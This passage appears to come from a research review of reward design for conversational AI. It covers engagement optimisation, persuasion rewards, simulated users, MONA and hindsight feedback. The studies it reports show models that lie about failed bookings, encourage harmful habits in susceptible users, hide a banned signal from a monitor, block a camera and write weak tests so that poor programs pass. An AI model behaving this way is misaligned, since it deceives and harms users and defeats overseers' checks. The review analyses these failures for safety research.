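Carroll and colleagues place ordinary RLHF in the second row because people compare replies after reading them, when the replies have already affected them. Hindsight ratings come even later, so the user's standards have more time to change. The third rule would protect Alice's original plan, but it would also hold her to that plan if her doctor told her the plan was unnecessary.

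### Engagement, donations and persuadable users

Some rewards directly encourage a model to influence the user. In 2023, the chatbot company Chai Research measured success by conversation length. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Neither measure distinguishes people who enjoy the conversation from people who have become dependent on it.

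Chat logs show what a reward for longer conversations might favor. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and users who are already attached to a chatbot may both invite such messages and stay longer. But a reward model trained to predict length from these logs would score such messages highly even if they didn't cause the longer conversations.

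A reward can also depend directly on what the user decides. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, trained one model to persuade people to give to charity. Their method tried several replies at each point in a simulated conversation of up to 15 turns and scored each reply by the donations that followed. The reward was the amount the simulated user finally agreed to give, divided by the maximum of $2. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. This procedure closely resembles CollabLLM's, except in what it rewards.

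The researchers trained a second model for emotional support. They counted a conversation as a success when a text-matching program found no negative thoughts or feelings left in the simulated user's description of its state. An assistant could pass that test by helping with the problem or by talking the user out of a justified worry.

Even without such a target, an easily persuaded simulated user lets an assistant score well without doing the task well. Wang and colleagues warn that some simulated users agree with the assistant's mistakes. Training can exploit this, because approval is then easier to get than a correct answer. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a role-playing simulator that responded too readily to a naive persuader. A second simulator, which tracked its beliefs explicitly in a probabilistic network, was less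 easily swayed. The choice of simulator also changed which leading models ranked as the most persuasive.

Simulated users also respond to different arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) measured how well language models and people agreed on which arguments changed someone's mind. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 to 0.18. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An assistant that learns to persuade simulated users may therefore fail to persuade people, but a test with simulated users may also miss emotional appeals that would work on people.

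A model can also raise its score by exploiting the judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models that learned to imitate people in conversation, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B as judge. The models raised their scores with very long replies, repeated affirmation and unnecessary clarifying questions. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but the models found others. All the tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. CollabLLM's interactivity rating may be open to the same tricks.

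### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it trains on the approval of users it can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B, a safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. In each round, the model had four kinds of conversation with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples, and the bottom sixteenth became thumbs-down examples. KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, then updated the model before the next round.

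| Setting | Assistant replies scored | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful habit, as in therapy | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip, table or event when the booking tool fails | 2 | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | 2 | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

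Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice setting comes closest to a future-aware reward. After reading the advice, the simulated user either did or didn't try the risky activity, such as smoking or gambling. Users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation, so the assistant earned more reward by getting the user to try it. Williams and colleagues built this link between harmful actions and better ratings into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

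They then made only some of the users susceptible. In the therapy setting, most users now rewarded honest advice, while a small minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' habits and give everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging only the susceptible users raised its average rating, which would have fallen if it had encouraged everyone.

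The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to identify. But the assistant also learned to identify them when the only clue was their favorite color. In another version, half the users were susceptible, and all users began with identical messages and no profile, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

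Neither of the two main remedies worked reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the added safety data, those tests had barely detected the problem, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model.

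The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o-mini had access to the failed tool calls and instructions that described hiding an error as deceptive, but it often missed this subtler tactic.

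These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they don't show that rewarding later consequences makes it worse. In two of the four settings the assistant wrote a single reply, so the reward covered only the next turn. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with horizons of one or two steps. They suspect their training method was too unstable over long conversations to exploit them.

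Real users' immediate ratings can also favor conversations that risk influencing them in harmful ways. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe cases, those involving distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Going back to next-turn rewards would therefore not remove the incentive to influence users.

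### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the foresight but changing where it comes from. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the model on one step at a time. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, judges how useful each step seems for what comes later. The two approaches maximize different quantities at each step:

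ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

In MONA, the overseer predicts the consequences of a step but must not observe them. In a conversation, the overseer's approval would be a next-turn reward from a rater who tries to predict how the reply will affect later turns.

MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward for behavior its developers don't want by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward the first step for making the second possible, even if the overseer would never notice the connection. Under MONA, the first step earns no reward for making the second possible unless the overseer already considers the first step a good idea.

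Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very simple tests and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward during training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

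In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. Farquhar and colleagues had generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with concern, and the monitor rarely detected this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it made about as many correct decisions as possible without knowing the nationality.

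The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. According to the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent did this 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA, it never did this and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

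A model trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. A surprising strategy that wins at Go is good because the rules determine the winner, but when an imperfect reward is used to score a conversation, a surprising strategy with a high score could be brilliant or harmful. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, and they developed it for much more capable ones.

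The amount of performance lost also depends on how good the overseer is. In the grid, adding errors to the approval made the agent fail more often unless it could look several steps ahead, but when it looked too far ahead, it started blocking the camera again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so much of the shortfall may come from too little training.

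None of these settings included a user whose mind the model could change. They support the claim that MONA prevents a model from exploiting its reward over several steps, but whether it would also prevent manipulation in conversation remains untested.

### Which failure does each method prevent?

Liang and colleagues, who proposed RLHS, distrust a rater's forecasts because an assistant can make a customer too optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, instead worry about relying on outcomes, since a model can reach a good-looking outcome in a way that nobody understands. Applying each method to the other's main example shows what that method leaves unsolved.

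Suppose MONA's overseer is the customer who wants an 8K television. The customer believes the assistant's false claim, expects a good purchase and approves. MONA can't prevent this because the deception takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't solve sycophancy. But the overseer could instead be an expert with the product's specifications, who would reject the claim without waiting for the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues even suggest prediction markets or whole research projects as sources of approval, since the overseer is needed only during training.

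A hindsight judge rating the loan application would learn whether each decision was right, and decisions were right most often when the rewritten text hinted at the applicant's nationality. The judge would therefore favor text with this hidden signal unless it recognized the signal. Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar test. They had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision from each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The hidden signal came back, even though training still covered only one step at a time.

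In a direct reply to RLHS, they cite this result as a weakness of hindsight feedback. For future systems that surpass human abilities, they consider it safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to deal with deception in single replies by other means, such as tools that help overseers check a model's work. The television and loan application examples don't show which risk is greater. The assistant in the shop gave one substantive answer and had little room for a plan over several steps, while an agent that works for days on a user's behalf has much more.

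### Does separating the outcome from the answer help?

RLHS withholds the conversation from the world model, so the assistant can't sway the prediction of what will happen. This partly answers the objection, because raising false hopes about a purchase brings no reward if the purchase then disappoints. But the assistant could still influence the standard by which the user judges the result.

Liang and colleagues assume in their theory that the user's preferences are fixed. That is reasonable in their shop, where the customer needs a particular feature throughout. In an open conversation, the assistant could persuade the customer that 8K is pointless. The customer would then buy an ordinary television, find it just as expected and give a good hindsight rating. The rating would be the same whether the assistant had given sensible advice or used a sales trick.

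The Claude conversations contain both kinds of case. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or family members, and many soon regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Those replies would probably have received low hindsight ratings. In about 50 other conversations, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted views of reality, and many had acted on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret, so their hindsight ratings might well have been favorable. A separate judge with reliable information could do better, but the protection would then come from the judge's independence rather than from waiting for the outcome.

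Scoring replies in hindsight can also reward deception that leads to a good decision. If a false warning about a cheap television makes the customer buy a better one, the warning gets the same hindsight value as honest advice that led to the same purchase. Williams and colleagues found that when their trained models reasoned before replying, they almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Rewarding an assistant for users' outcomes could make that justification even easier to apply.

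### Why the separation doesn't cover CollabLLM

MR, as Wu and colleagues define it, has no such separation. The simulated user responds to the assistant's words and the judge reads them, so a persuasive reply can affect both.

CollabLLM's main protection against this is its hidden goal, which the assistant can't change. If the user wanted a function that keeps every word, persuading them to accept a different one doesn't make the code pass its tests. The other parts of the reward lack this protection. For code, another 600 tokens of checking and correction lower the reward by 0.3 points. If that work would raise the chance of passing the tests by less than 30 percentage points, the assistant scores higher on average by convincing the user that the code is finished, as long as the judge's rating stays the same, even if the user would have preferred to keep checking.

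Training one reply at a time doesn't make CollabLLM equivalent to MONA either. Its DPO version trains this way on ready-made pairs, with GPT-4o continuing the conversation, but the score still depends on how the continuation turns out. This is close to the arrangement that brought back the hidden signal in the loan test. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. Simulating outcomes with the AI system itself, as CollabLLM's online versions do, ranks fifth. Observing the outcome in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, ranks last.

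They see it as an advantage of simulation that a model can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. If a simulated user is indifferent to emotional appeals, training won't reward the model for using them. Making simulated users more realistic reduces simulation error, but it also lets the model practice exploiting real human weaknesses. A developer who adds loneliness or gullibility to a simulated user therefore needs a reward that doesn't rise when the model exploits those traits.
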